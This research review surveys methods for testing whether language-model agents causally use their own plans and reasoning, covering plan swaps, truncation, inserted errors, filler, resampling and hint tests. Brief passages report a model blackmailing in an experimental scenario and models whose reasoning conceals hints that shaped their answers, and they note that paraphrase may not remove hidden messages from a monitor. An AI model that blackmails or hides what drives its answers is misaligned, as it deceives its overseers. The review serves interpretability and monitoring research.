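In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models learned grade-school mathematics from reasoning that the researchers had swapped between unrelated problems. The models still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problem correctly, although they never wrote a valid line of reasoning. The paper warns that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model. The result may not carry over to an executing session, because those models had learned to work alongside irrelevant text and the session hasn't been trained that way on the experimenter's outlines. It is still a good reason to include the length-matched filler arm.

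Most of what a reader gains from a model's reasoning seems to carry over to other models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model predicted other models' answers with and without reading some reasoning first. Reading a Llama model's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. The reasoning may have given away the answer in some cases, so this doesn't show that the judge followed the argument.

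Paraphrasing the plan would help to show whether fresh sessions can follow it from its ordinary meaning alone. Someone who has seen only the plan rewrites it, and fresh sessions receive the new version. If they follow it as often as the original, they don't need the model's exact wording. It's better for a person or a different model to write the paraphrase, because another session of the same model might preserve associations specific to that model.

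A drop in adherence would be harder to interpret, because the original wording might have had a special meaning for the model or the paraphrase might have lost information. If "the white coat comes off" becomes "someone removes a garment", the hint about the doctor is gone, and any careful reader would miss it too. The experimenter can ask people to predict the culprit from each version. If people do equally well with both but the sessions do worse with the paraphrase, it becomes more plausible that the original wording had a special meaning for the model.

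Some evidence suggests that a plan's ordinary meaning is usually enough for a fresh session to act on it. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use paraphrased versions of its reasoning didn't reduce its performance. That model is now old, and it could adapt to the new wording during training, whereas a fresh session reading a paraphrased plan could not.

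### Sufficient for a reader, but used by the writer?

When a reader succeeds because of the text, the text was sufficient for that reader under those conditions, but the writer may not have relied on it. For example, a model might decide on the doctor before writing anything, then produce an outline only because the user asked for one. Another model could still follow that outline perfectly.

Bachmann and colleagues give an example of a model not using its own reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long attempt at a competition problem and then correctly answered 80. Its chance of success had not risen during the attempt, and the model wrote that the answer was a guess. Another model given the end of that trace could copy the 80 and get the problem right.

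If QwQ's garbled text does help QwQ, the same text may still be useless to a different reader. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the model that wrote the text did not use it.

The separate-session test has an advantage over these experiments because the same model writes and reads the plan. But the session that wrote the plan also has H in its context, which includes its earlier reasoning and any steps it has already completed. A swapped-plan effect in fresh sessions, which see only the task T and a plan, shows that

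P(a′ | T, p′) > P(a′ | T, p)

The writer causally uses the outline only if the same inequality holds with H on both sides. It may not hold, because the writer can go back to the reasoning in which it chose the doctor. To test whether the writer relies on the outline, the experimenter has to change the outline while leaving that history in the context.

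## Do agents depend on the plans in their own history?

An agent works in a loop. It reasons about what to do, takes an action such as opening a file, and reads the result, which researchers call an observation. The loop repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of steps. The software adds all the reasoning, actions and observations to the context, so the agent's plan is normally in the same context as everything it has done since.

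Some researchers measure plan adherence by comparing an agent's actions with its plan. Others remove or alter the plan and check whether the agent's behavior changes, which comes closer to testing whether the agent uses the plan.

### How often agents keep to a declared plan

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* ran the same tasks under three conditions. In the no-plan condition, the agent received only the task. In the plan-as-context condition, the model chose a planning style and wrote a plan, which the software passed to an ordinary agent loop without forcing the loop to follow it. In the enforced condition, the software ran the task through an executor built for the chosen style. The styles were a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals, and a search that tries several candidate plans.

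The team's order-matching verifier scored the plan-as-context runs, and the table gives the share that carried out every checkable step in the declared order.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
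| WebArena (using websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1%.

Agents kept to longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this decline is simple arithmetic, because one missed step fails the whole plan. If an agent carries out each step with probability q, it keeps to a plan of n steps with probability

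qⁿ

DeepSeek-V4 kept to 36.7% of the plans with four or five steps, which implies a q of about 0.80 per step. That rate predicts about 23% for plans with six or seven steps, close to the actual 21.4%. The decline can therefore be explained without the plan losing influence as the run goes on. For Gemma, the same calculation predicts 36%, but the actual figure was 4.8%. The plan may have lost influence in those runs, or the longer plans may have belonged to harder tasks.

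All these figures are rough. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the verifier's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.35, so even people often disagree about whether a run followed its plan.

The researchers also report no such figures for agents without a plan. Even without one, an agent asked to put a hot mug in a cabinet is likely to find the mug before heating it.

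### Plans in everyday coding work

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* draws on 5,851 recordings of developers working with coding agents, of which 2,646 contained both a stated plan and a log of actions. The researchers sorted planned steps and logged actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

where P is the planned sequence, L is the log, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of types that appears in both in the same order. If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but runs the test before the edit and then stops, two of the three steps match in order and the divergence is one-third. The average was 0.357.

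This measure tends to overstate how much of its plan an agent carries out, because it counts a plan to edit the login page as carried out if the agent edits any file. The typical recording had 59 actions and six planned steps, so many steps would match an action by chance. The measure can also understate the result, because a model extracted the plans, and about 19% of the steps in a hand-checked sample didn't appear in the agent's text. Such steps can be wrongly counted as abandoned when the agent never proposed them.

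In 535 recordings, the agent also had two plans, a formal task list and a prose description of its next steps, which overlapped only weakly. The task list usually followed the wording of the request, while the prose came later, after the agent had read some code. An experimenter who wants to swap the plan has to decide which of these to replace, because the agent may follow one that is left in place.

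How far an agent strayed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed or deleted its code (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.74 to 1.35). Many departures may therefore have been sensible responses to what the agent found, and an agent that revises its plan because of new information has still used the plan.

### From reasoning to decision, and from decision to action

An agent may reach a planned step dozens of actions after writing the plan. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), by contrast, studied decisions that an agent announces immediately before it acts. Language models played Texas Hold'em in a simulator. On each turn, a model wrote its reasoning, announced a decision such as "call" on a labelled line, and then issued its action in a fixed format. The action contradicted the labelled decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner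 and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Wang also tried inferring the decision from phrases in the reasoning, such as "should raise". By that method, Haiku contradicted itself 26.4% of the time and Flash-Lite 22.0%. The difference came from the scoring, because models often consider several actions before settling on one, and the program picked up options they had rejected. The same mistake could affect a test of the ski-hotel mystery if a scorer took the culprit's name from a passage where the model was still choosing between the doctor and the cook.

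The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In a separate experiment, each model wrote its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call) and a rule for comparing them. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, restated the rule, and called, although it required a raise.

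Haiku misapplied its rule in this way in 11.3% of decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 3.1%. All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were too cautious, which suggests that a habit of caution, rather than poor arithmetic, interfered with applying the rule. In a side-by-side comparison, Haiku's rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8% when Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically.

A rule that the model states and then has to apply is more like a plan than the one-word decision is, and it had less influence on what the model did. The near-perfect match between decision and action doesn't show that the decision caused the action, because Wang didn't change the announced decision to see whether the action would change with it.

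A model doesn't always act on what it says, even when it says it just before acting. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving around a simple grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

### When software enforces the plan

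In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 0.48 in the plan-as-context condition to 0.92 with the best executor, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.36 to 0.44.

The 0.92 comes from the search executor, which carries out several candidate plans and has a judge model pick the best run. Extra attempts explain part of the gain, since the no-plan agent also improved when given three attempts and the same judge. Search still led it by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld, depending on the model. The hierarchical executor reached 0.84 with DeepSeek-V4, while the executor for fixed plans reached 0.56.

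None of this shows that the model used its plan. If a program instructs an agent to take the mug and then, once it has done so, to heat the mug, the steps will happen in the planned order even if the model would ignore a written plan, because the program, not the model, is following the plan. The researchers didn't run their verifier on these runs, since the executors guarantee the order.

Enforcing the order of steps didn't guarantee that the agent finished the plan. Hierarchical plans on ALFWorld had 10 to 13 steps on average, and agents completed the whole plan in only 30% to 41% of runs before their budget ran out. The step-by-step executor always completed its plans, but it could revise the remaining steps.

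The hierarchical executor most resembles a test with separate sessions. An orchestrator divides the task into subgoals, hands them to workers and combines the results. To treat a worker as an executing session, an experimenter would need to know whether its context contains only its own subgoal, the whole plan, or the earlier workers' observations as well. The paper's description of the method covers the delegation but doesn't specify the workers' contexts. The researchers also didn't alter any worker's subgoal, so the results can't show how much the workers' actions depended on what they received.

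Placing a plan in the context barely changed success rates. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 rose from 0.44 without a plan to 0.48 with one, and Qwen3.6-35B rose from 0.535 to 0.540. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 fell from 0.38 to 0.36. These small differences don't mean that the agents ignored their plans, because a plan can change what an agent does without making it more successful.

### Changing an agent's instructions

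*From Plan to Action* tested how agents behave when their plan is altered. Four models were run on the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch it, and validate the patch. The other versions removed the whole plan, removed or added a phase, reordered the phases, or repeated the plan every five steps.

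The developers of the agent software put this plan in the system prompt, so the results concern instructions rather than plans that the agents wrote for themselves.

The researchers scored compliance as

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

where PPC is the share of planned phases that occur, POC is the share that first occur in the right relative order, and PPF is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were planned or occurred. Average scores under the standard plan ranged from 0.72 to 0.92. The formula is forgiving. An agent that goes through all four phases and no others, but reproduces the bug before it looks for the code, still scores 0.91. Changes in individual phases are more informative.

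The best evidence that the plan affected actions comes from the version without the reproduction phase. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently with this shorter plan than with no plan. Omitting the phase from a written plan made the models less likely to reproduce bugs than leaving them to their default behavior. That default was still strong, since traces of the phase appeared in many runs even when the plan omitted it.

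Adding phases to the plan had mixed effects. When the plan included running the project's existing tests first and again at the end, GPT-5 mini consistently did so. Devstral-small also ran them twice, but ran the first round after finding the relevant code.

Reordering the plan was less informative for DeepSeek-V3. The new order put the patch before the reproduction test, and the model often went directly from finding the code to patching it. It did much the same without any plan, so a shared disposition could entirely explain why its actions matched the reordered plan.

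Removing the whole plan lowered success for all four models. The two DeepSeek models lost the most, although they often skipped or reordered phases when they had the plan. A plan may help an agent in ways that a compliance score doesn't measure, such as keeping it from stopping too early. The DeepSeek models' runs were simpler without a plan, which fits that explanation.

A plan can also lead an agent into a mistake. Without the plan, each model solved between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to solve with the plan. The researchers repeated the runs to allow for random variation, which left between 4 and 16 of these bugs for each model. When they read these cases, they found that the standard plan had led the models to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep revising the patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, the models skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers suspect that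 the models may have seen some of the fixes in training, but the effort wasted on faulty tests still suggests that the plan influenced the work.

Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models. The researchers attribute this to better focus, but closer adherence to the plan does not explain the improvement well, because the compliance score rose only slightly for DeepSeek-V3 and fell from 0.72 to 0.42 in DeepSeek-R1's unsuccessful runs.

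### Replaying a run without its plan

Mehta and Datta studied plans that the agents wrote themselves. Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-70B on 80 ALFWorld tasks. Before the agent's second action, they prompted it to list, in order, the physical actions it would take. The prompt and the agent's answer stayed in its context for the rest of the run. Mehta and Datta call these two messages the plan exchange.

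They then built a second history with the same thoughts, actions and observations but without the plan exchange. At every step, they ran the model on both histories and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network's layers compute, just before it began its next response. For each of 15 layers, they calculated

contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

where h_A is the hidden state with the plan exchange and h_B is the state without it. The contrast is 0 if the two states point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The method's name is replay pairing.

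The contrast was practically zero before the plan exchange, when the histories were identical. It averaged 0.453 across the layers at the first action after the exchange and fell to 0.110 one step later. In Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model tested on 20 tasks, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

Replay pairing holds the history fixed, as a test of causal use requires, but it compares hidden states instead of actions. Mehta and Datta discarded what the model wrote from the plan-free history. Quite different hidden states can lead to the same action, and a small difference can change the action when the choice is close, so comparing hidden states doesn't show whether the agent would have acted differently without the plan.

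The steep fall is also hard to interpret. At the first measurement, the plan exchange is the newest material in one history and absent from the other. One step later, both histories end with the same action and observation. Unrelated text inserted at the same point, such as a weather report, might produce a similar fall. Mehta and Datta say that isolating the effect of the plan's content would require further controls, including filler of the same length, shuffled plans and paraphrases.

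The replayed thoughts can repeat parts of the plan, so the contrast may also shrink even when the agent is still acting on its plan as restated in those thoughts.

Reasoning models make this problem worse because they restate the plan as they work. Mehta and Datta tried deleting earlier reasoning from only the plan-free history, using a version of DeepSeek-R1. The contrast before the plan exchange should have been zero, but at one layer it was 0.0199, so the deletion itself had changed the model's state. Deleting the reasoning from both histories avoids this, but Mehta and Datta have only five such pairs and no longer have the program that produced them.

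The pattern may also be specific to Llama models. In 15 tasks with Qwen3-32B, which reasoned before each action, the contrast grew over the run and reached about 0.13, so a rapid fall isn't universal. Those runs were longer and the experiment was exploratory, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models.

Mehta and Datta found little evidence connecting the contrast with behaviour. In 31 runs that a judge model scored as poorly aligned with the plan, the contrast first dropped below 0.05 an average of about 4.5 steps before the first departure. But if the contrast drops early in most runs, it will usually precede a departure whether or not the two are related. Mehta and Datta also added the measured difference to the model's hidden state while it worked. At the lowest strength, the success rate went from 54.7% to 56.0%, with an interval of −8.0 to +11.3 points for the change. Higher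 strengths lowered the success rate.

Putting the plan's text back into the context during the run didn't help either. Across 30 tasks, the number that agents solved with repeated reminders differed by at most one from the number they solved without them. The coding agents in *From Plan to Action*, by contrast, did better with reminders. Reminders may have helped there because bug fixing adds more text after the plan, or because a developer's workflow is more useful than a plan that the agent wrote at the start. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

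### Keeping the plan and deleting the rest

On a long task, an agent can produce more text than its context can hold, so the software has to summarise or delete older messages. Deleting them is called context eviction. If an agent mainly needs the plan from its history, protecting the plan from deletion should prevent most of the damage. Mehta and Datta tested this with Llama-3.1-70B on 30 ALFWorld tasks, running each task five times under each eviction policy.

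| Text that stays in the context | Successful runs out of 150 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| System prompt and four latest messages | 33 | 22.0% |
| System prompt, four latest messages and the plan exchange | 31 | 20.7% |
| System prompt, four latest messages and occasional plan reminders | 37 | 24.7% |

The last policy used a detector trained on hidden states to trigger about six reminders per run. Neither way of preserving the plan came close to making up for the lost history.

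The plan may still have been useful to the agents. A plan to find a mug, heat it and put it away doesn't record which cupboards the agent has searched or whether the mug is already hot. Even an agent that relied heavily on its plan could get lost without that information. Mehta and Datta therefore recommend that software keep a broader record of the task, including its goal, constraints, important results and unfinished subgoals.

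The experiment also did not test agents with only the plan exchange removed from the full history, which would best show whether they depend on the plan. If they still succeeded about 57% of the time, they evidently did not need the plan's text. A large drop would suggest that they needed it, provided that removing an equally long but irrelevant exchange did not lower the success rate.

Mehta and Datta kept only the totals, not the results for individual tasks, so they can't calculate intervals that allow for repeated runs of the same task. The policies also left different amounts of text in the context. The gap between full and evicted histories is large enough to take seriously, but the two-run gap between eviction with and without the plan means very little.

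### A narrower claim

The abstract of the paper's first version, *Plans Don't Persist* (2026), cited the falling contrast in replay pairing as evidence that standard agents don't carry their plans forward and depend on the plan remaining in the context. The revised version, *Plans Fade Fast*, says only that the measured effect of keeping the plan exchange shrinks quickly in the Llama models, and that this doesn't show the model has erased the plan.

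The revised paper drops two other results from the first abstract. The first was a 12.4-fold fall in contrast on HotpotQA questions. Mehta and Datta later excluded those runs because the plan had leaked into the plan-free history. The second was a claim that deleting earlier reasoning from only one history recovered a hidden plan signal in a reasoning model. The revised paper treats that procedure as a source of error and gives no recovery figure.

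The first abstract attributed the 34.7-point drop in success to evicting the plan. The revision says the drop can't be attributed to the plan, because the same policy also deleted observations and actions.

Part of the original claim holds for any standard transformer, because a plan can influence a later step only through its own text or through text the agent wrote under the plan's influence. How much of the influence comes through each is still unknown.

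Mehta and Datta say that replay pairing isn't an eviction experiment, because the plan-free history never contained the plan. This distinction matters less for software that rebuilds the context from text at each step, because deleting the plan exchange just before a step would leave exactly the text that the plan-free history contains at that step. It does matter if the software keeps its cached keys and values, because the model computed those for the words after the plan while the plan was still in the context.

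With rebuilt contexts, a small change would turn replay pairing into a behavioural test. The researchers could let the model act many times from each history and compare the actions. They could also add a third history with an altered plan. For example, in a task that allows either, the plan could be changed from putting a mug in the microwave to putting it in the fridge.

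## How do tests within a single trace compare?

In a within-trace test, the experimenter edits, removes or resamples text inside one trace and observes what follows. For example, they could alter the plan in an agent's history and then let the agent act. Researchers have mostly used such tests on the reasoning a model writes before answering a question, and much less on plans.

Tests within a single trace also start a new run, because the software has to feed the altered text to the model. They differ from separate-session tests in how much of the original trace the new run receives. An executing session gets the task, the plan and perhaps some earlier results. In a within-trace test, the model usually gets everything up to the edit, including the reasoning where it made its choices.

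### Cutting the reasoning short

Many current tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered a model's reasoning in four ways. They collected 100 samples of reasoning from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question in eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

The truncation test cuts each sample of reasoning after every sentence in turn, starting with no sentences, and has the model answer from what is left. If that answer already matches the one the model gives after its full reasoning, the model didn't need the rest to reach it. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

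Reasoning could also change answers without improving them much. Truncation had its second-largest effect on the logic questions, yet reasoning raised accuracy on them by only about one percentage point.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models that reason at length. They stopped the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point in only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. In the tool-choice task, the closest of their tasks to an agent's work, the answer almost never changed, and the model would almost always have picked the same tool without reasoning.

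Early answers don't always last, however. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) looks at how models interpret the word "some", which can mean "some but not all" or "at least one". When the researchers cut EXAONE-Deep's reasoning after 128 tokens, it chose "some but not all" in 61.5% of cases, compared with 17.9% by the end of its reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce earlier reports that a model's internal activity reveals its final answer early. The attempt used a smaller model and a weaker detector than the original work, so it doesn't refute those reports.

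Truncating a plan has the same weakness as the no-plan arm. It shows what the model does by default but not whether a different plan would change that. To test that, the experimenter has to replace text as well as remove it.

### Inserting an error

Lanham and colleagues also had a second model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake. The original model then continued from there and answered. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The altered sentence said 20% instead of 24%, and the model used that number to calculate 6% instead of 7.2%. Because 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%.

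Inserting a mistake into the trace is close to swapping a plan, but a mistake gives a capable model a good reason to ignore the new text. Changing the murderer in a story plan from the doctor to the cook doesn't give it that reason, because both choices are equally correct.

The position of the altered text also matters. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) studied worked solutions to school mathematics problems, which usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the answer line but kept all the reasoning, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the original effect came from the model copying the stated answer.

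He then kept the reasoning correct and changed only the answer line. Models with about 7 billion parameters scored at or near zero, because they generally repeated the wrong answer. Larger models did this much less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1%.

An agent's trace often states the same part of a plan more than once. Suppose the outline names the doctor as the culprit, and just before writing chapter seven the model adds, "Now I'll unmask the doctor." If the experimenter changes only the outline, the reminder still names the doctor. If the experimenter changes only the reminder, the model may follow it without using the outline.

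Garcia recommends three checks for tests that corrupt reasoning: measuring how well the model does from the question alone, recording where the text states its answer, and trying the corruption at every position. All three would be useful in a test of plans.

### Rewording and filler

In the paraphrase test, Lanham and colleagues reworded the beginning of the reasoning and had the model write the rest. Performance stayed about the same, which suggested that the benefit of the reasoning didn't depend on its exact wording. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) cautions that rewording a text may not remove information hidden in it.

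A paraphrase test alone gives little evidence about whether a model uses its plan. Rewording the plan should not change the behaviour of a model that follows the plan's meaning, or of a model that ignores the plan. The result is informative only if replacing the plan with a different one changes the model's behaviour.

The filler test replaces the reasoning with meaningless text to find out whether a model benefits from the extra computation of processing more tokens. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that strings of dots didn't improve accuracy on any of their tasks.

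Newer results are mixed. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a DeepSeek model's accuracy on one addition task rose from 54% to about 72% when the prompt included 100 to 500 filler dots, numbers or letters. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler also helped Qwen3-235B, but the effect varied with the task, the prompt and the type of filler. In one multiplication test, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy slightly, while lists of animals or colours lowered it almost to zero. *Think Fast* (2026) found no overall effect of filler on frontier models across a range of benchmarks.

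Replacing an outline with filler may do more than remove information, because the filler itself may help or disrupt the model. Using several kinds of filler would show how much the result depends on which kind is used.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Instead of writing new text, an experimenter can keep the trace up to a certain sentence and have the model write the rest again many times. Macar and colleagues, who used this method on their blackmail scenario, calculated a sentence's importance as

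importance = D_KL( p(outcome | sentence replaced) ‖ p(outcome | sentence kept) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. A new sentence counted as a replacement only if it differed in meaning from the old one, as in *Thought Anchors*.

The method can show that a plausible motive for the blackmail, such as the model's wish to survive, has little effect. Some traces contained sentences about this wish, but even when Macar and colleagues removed the idea from the whole trace, its importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, below that of the planning sentences.

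For the ski-hotel mystery, the experimenter could keep everything before the outline names the killer and have the model continue from there 100 times. Suppose the outline names the doctor in 60 runs and the cook in 40. All the runs share the same context before the name, so chance alone determines which name each one gets. If the later chapters expose the character named as the killer in the outline, neither the model's habits nor its earlier reasoning can explain the difference between the two groups.

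Resampling the outline is a randomised experiment that uses only the model's own text, so the model has no clumsy edit to react to. But each outline leads to different chapters, so the experimenter can't tell whether chapter seven depends on the outline directly or only on the earlier chapters. Replay pairing holds the steps after the outline fixed but compares hidden states rather than actions. The experimenter also learns little from resampling if 99 of the 100 outlines name the doctor, and then has to go back to an earlier point in the reasoning, before the model settled on him.

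### When a fixed rule links a checklist to a decision

It is often hard to say exactly how an edit should change a model's answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing tasks where the model first fills in a structured piece of text and a fixed rule then determines the decision from that text. Each edit to the text therefore implies one correct decision.

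In RiceChem, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking items on a checklist as true or false. The grade is the sum of the points for the items marked true. If the researchers change a three-point item from true to false, the grade should drop by three. In AVeriTeC, the answers to yes-or-no questions determine whether a claim is true. In TabFact, the model writes a database query to check a statement against a table. In CRUXEval, it tracks the variables in a short program step by step to predict the output.

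The researchers tested 12 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They corrected the structure if it was wrong and introduced an error if it was right. Each model then received the original input with the edited structure and decided again. The table gives unweighted averages across the models.

| Task | Decision matched the model's own structure | Decision matched the edited structure | Both |
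|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The final column is the strictest measure because it requires the decision to match the structure both before and after the edit. On TabFact, the models followed edited queries more often than their own, so failure to follow edits doesn't fully explain a low score there.

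Larger models weren't always more likely to follow the edits. On RiceChem, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own structure 83% of the time and the edited one equally often. On CRUXEval, its match rate fell from 74% with its own structure to 17% with the edited one. The CRUXEval prompt still included the program, so a model that was good enough at reading code could work out the real output and ignore the edited steps. On RiceChem, models were poor at giving the right grade directly, so they had more reason to rely on the checklist.

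Likewise, an edited plan should be more likely to determine an action when the model can't work out that action from the rest of the context, as with an arbitrary choice of door colours. But these percentages don't estimate how often models follow their plans, because a checklist contains claims about a student's work, and an edit can make them false. A model that reads the work and keeps its original grade may have good reason to.

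The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected it. Somov and colleagues conclude that it is easier to disrupt a decision than to repair it. However, they could correct only structures the model had got wrong. These probably came from harder examples, so the difference may partly reflect difficulty.

In a further experiment with eight models, the researchers had a program apply the rule, so the model only had to pass the structure to the program. In most cases, this reduced the gap between the first and last columns to less than 3 percentage points. The exact improvement is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent figures for some of the original AVeriTeC gaps. The experiment shows that models can usually pass on an edited structure, but the program makes the decision, much as an executor can enforce the order of an agent's plan.

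Telling Qwen-3 8B to trust the structure over everything else raised its strict score on RiceChem from 52% to 63% but lowered it on AVeriTeC from 31% to 21%. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the RiceChem score to 73%, but the AVeriTeC score was still only 29%.

### An edit can change the process it is meant to measure

When a model doesn't follow an edit, it may have been ignoring the original text, or it may have stopped relying on that text because of the edit. The Brown University study *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker et al., 2026) found evidence of the second possibility in GPT-OSS-20B.

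The model added pairs of three-digit numbers. To add 435 to 111, for example, it wrote that 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed one number in this working and checked whether the next result changed to match. If they changed the 511 at the start of the second sum to 611, they checked whether the next total became 641 or stayed at 541. They did this at five points in the working, for 256 problems. On average, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time. Even at the end, where it only had to copy the final total, it copied the altered number about half the time.

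For the second sum, the model followed the change 21.1% of the time. Kang and colleagues then recorded the model's attention patterns while it solved other, unedited problems, and forced it to use those patterns while it read the altered sum. The figure rose to 73.3%. With patterns recorded from other edited runs, the figure was 14.7%, so fixing the attention patterns didn't by itself explain the rise.

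This suggests that the model normally relies on the earlier total but attends elsewhere when the total looks wrong. If so, the 21.1% greatly underestimates how much the model uses its working in an ordinary run. But forcing an attention pattern on the model could itself make it depend on the altered number more than it normally would. The problems were also easy enough that the model might not have needed written working.

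When the researchers let the model continue freely after an edit, it openly corrected the mistake in 73.3% of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand and carried it through to the final answer in 3.3%. A second model labelled all 3,072 continuations, and its labels gave figures of 66.6% and 11.7%.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that four recent open-weight models were bad at telling whether someone had changed their reasoning. The researchers warned the models that the reasoning might have been altered, and altered it in half the cases. Accuracy was mostly only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. They were also no better at recognising changes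 to their own reasoning than to another model's.

These results don't necessarily conflict. An arithmetic mistake is easier to notice than a missing passage, and a model may respond to an odd number without being able to report that someone changed it. When Napa and colleagues inserted an irrelevant step and told the models about it, the models identified the inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. For deleted or reworded steps, the rates were in the low single digits.

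Both studies give an experimenter another reason to make an altered plan fit the rest of the trace, including any reasoning about who makes the best killer.

### Leaving out an influence is different from ignoring a plan

Hint tests are another common way to study faithfulness. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is A", and select the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. They then measure how often the model's reasoning mentions the hint in those cases.

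Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For hints that suggested the model had obtained the answer improperly, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Anthropic noted that the questions were multiple-choice and may not have been hard enough to need written reasoning.

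Newer studies often report higher rates of acknowledging hints, but the rates depend on whether researchers read the reasoning trace or the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but in none of the answers it showed to users. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 99.3% and 79.9%. DeepSeek R1 acknowledged hints in 95.5% of its reasoning traces, far more than in Anthropic's tests. The two studies used different questions, hints and methods of judging, so the increase doesn't show that the model became more honest.

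Hint tests check whether something that influenced the model is missing from its text. A test of plan use checks whether something in the text influenced the model. A model can pass one test and fail the other. A model that hides the influence of the user's complaint about his doctor but depends on its outline would fail a hint test and pass a test of plan use. Another model might openly mention the complaint but write the chapters from habit, without using the outline.

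Macar and colleagues found that reasoning can influence an answer even when it leaves out an important cause. They gave a model questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and picked out 40 reasoning traces in which it chose that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning.

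### What each family can rule out

| | Separate sessions | Within one trace |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The task, the instruction for the step and any results passed on | The task and all text before the edit, and sometimes the text after it |
| What changes | The plan the session receives | A plan, a reasoning step or a statement of the answer |
| Rival explanation it removes | The model's private reasoning or earlier steps carried the work to the planned result | The plan works only when the model reads it without its own history |
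| Access it needs | Ordinary requests to the model | The ability to change the model's earlier text and have it continue |
| Typical failure | The session lacks information, or follows the plan because it has little else to go on | Other text restores the original choice, or the model treats the edit as a mistake |

Both families can test for a shared disposition by swapping the plan.

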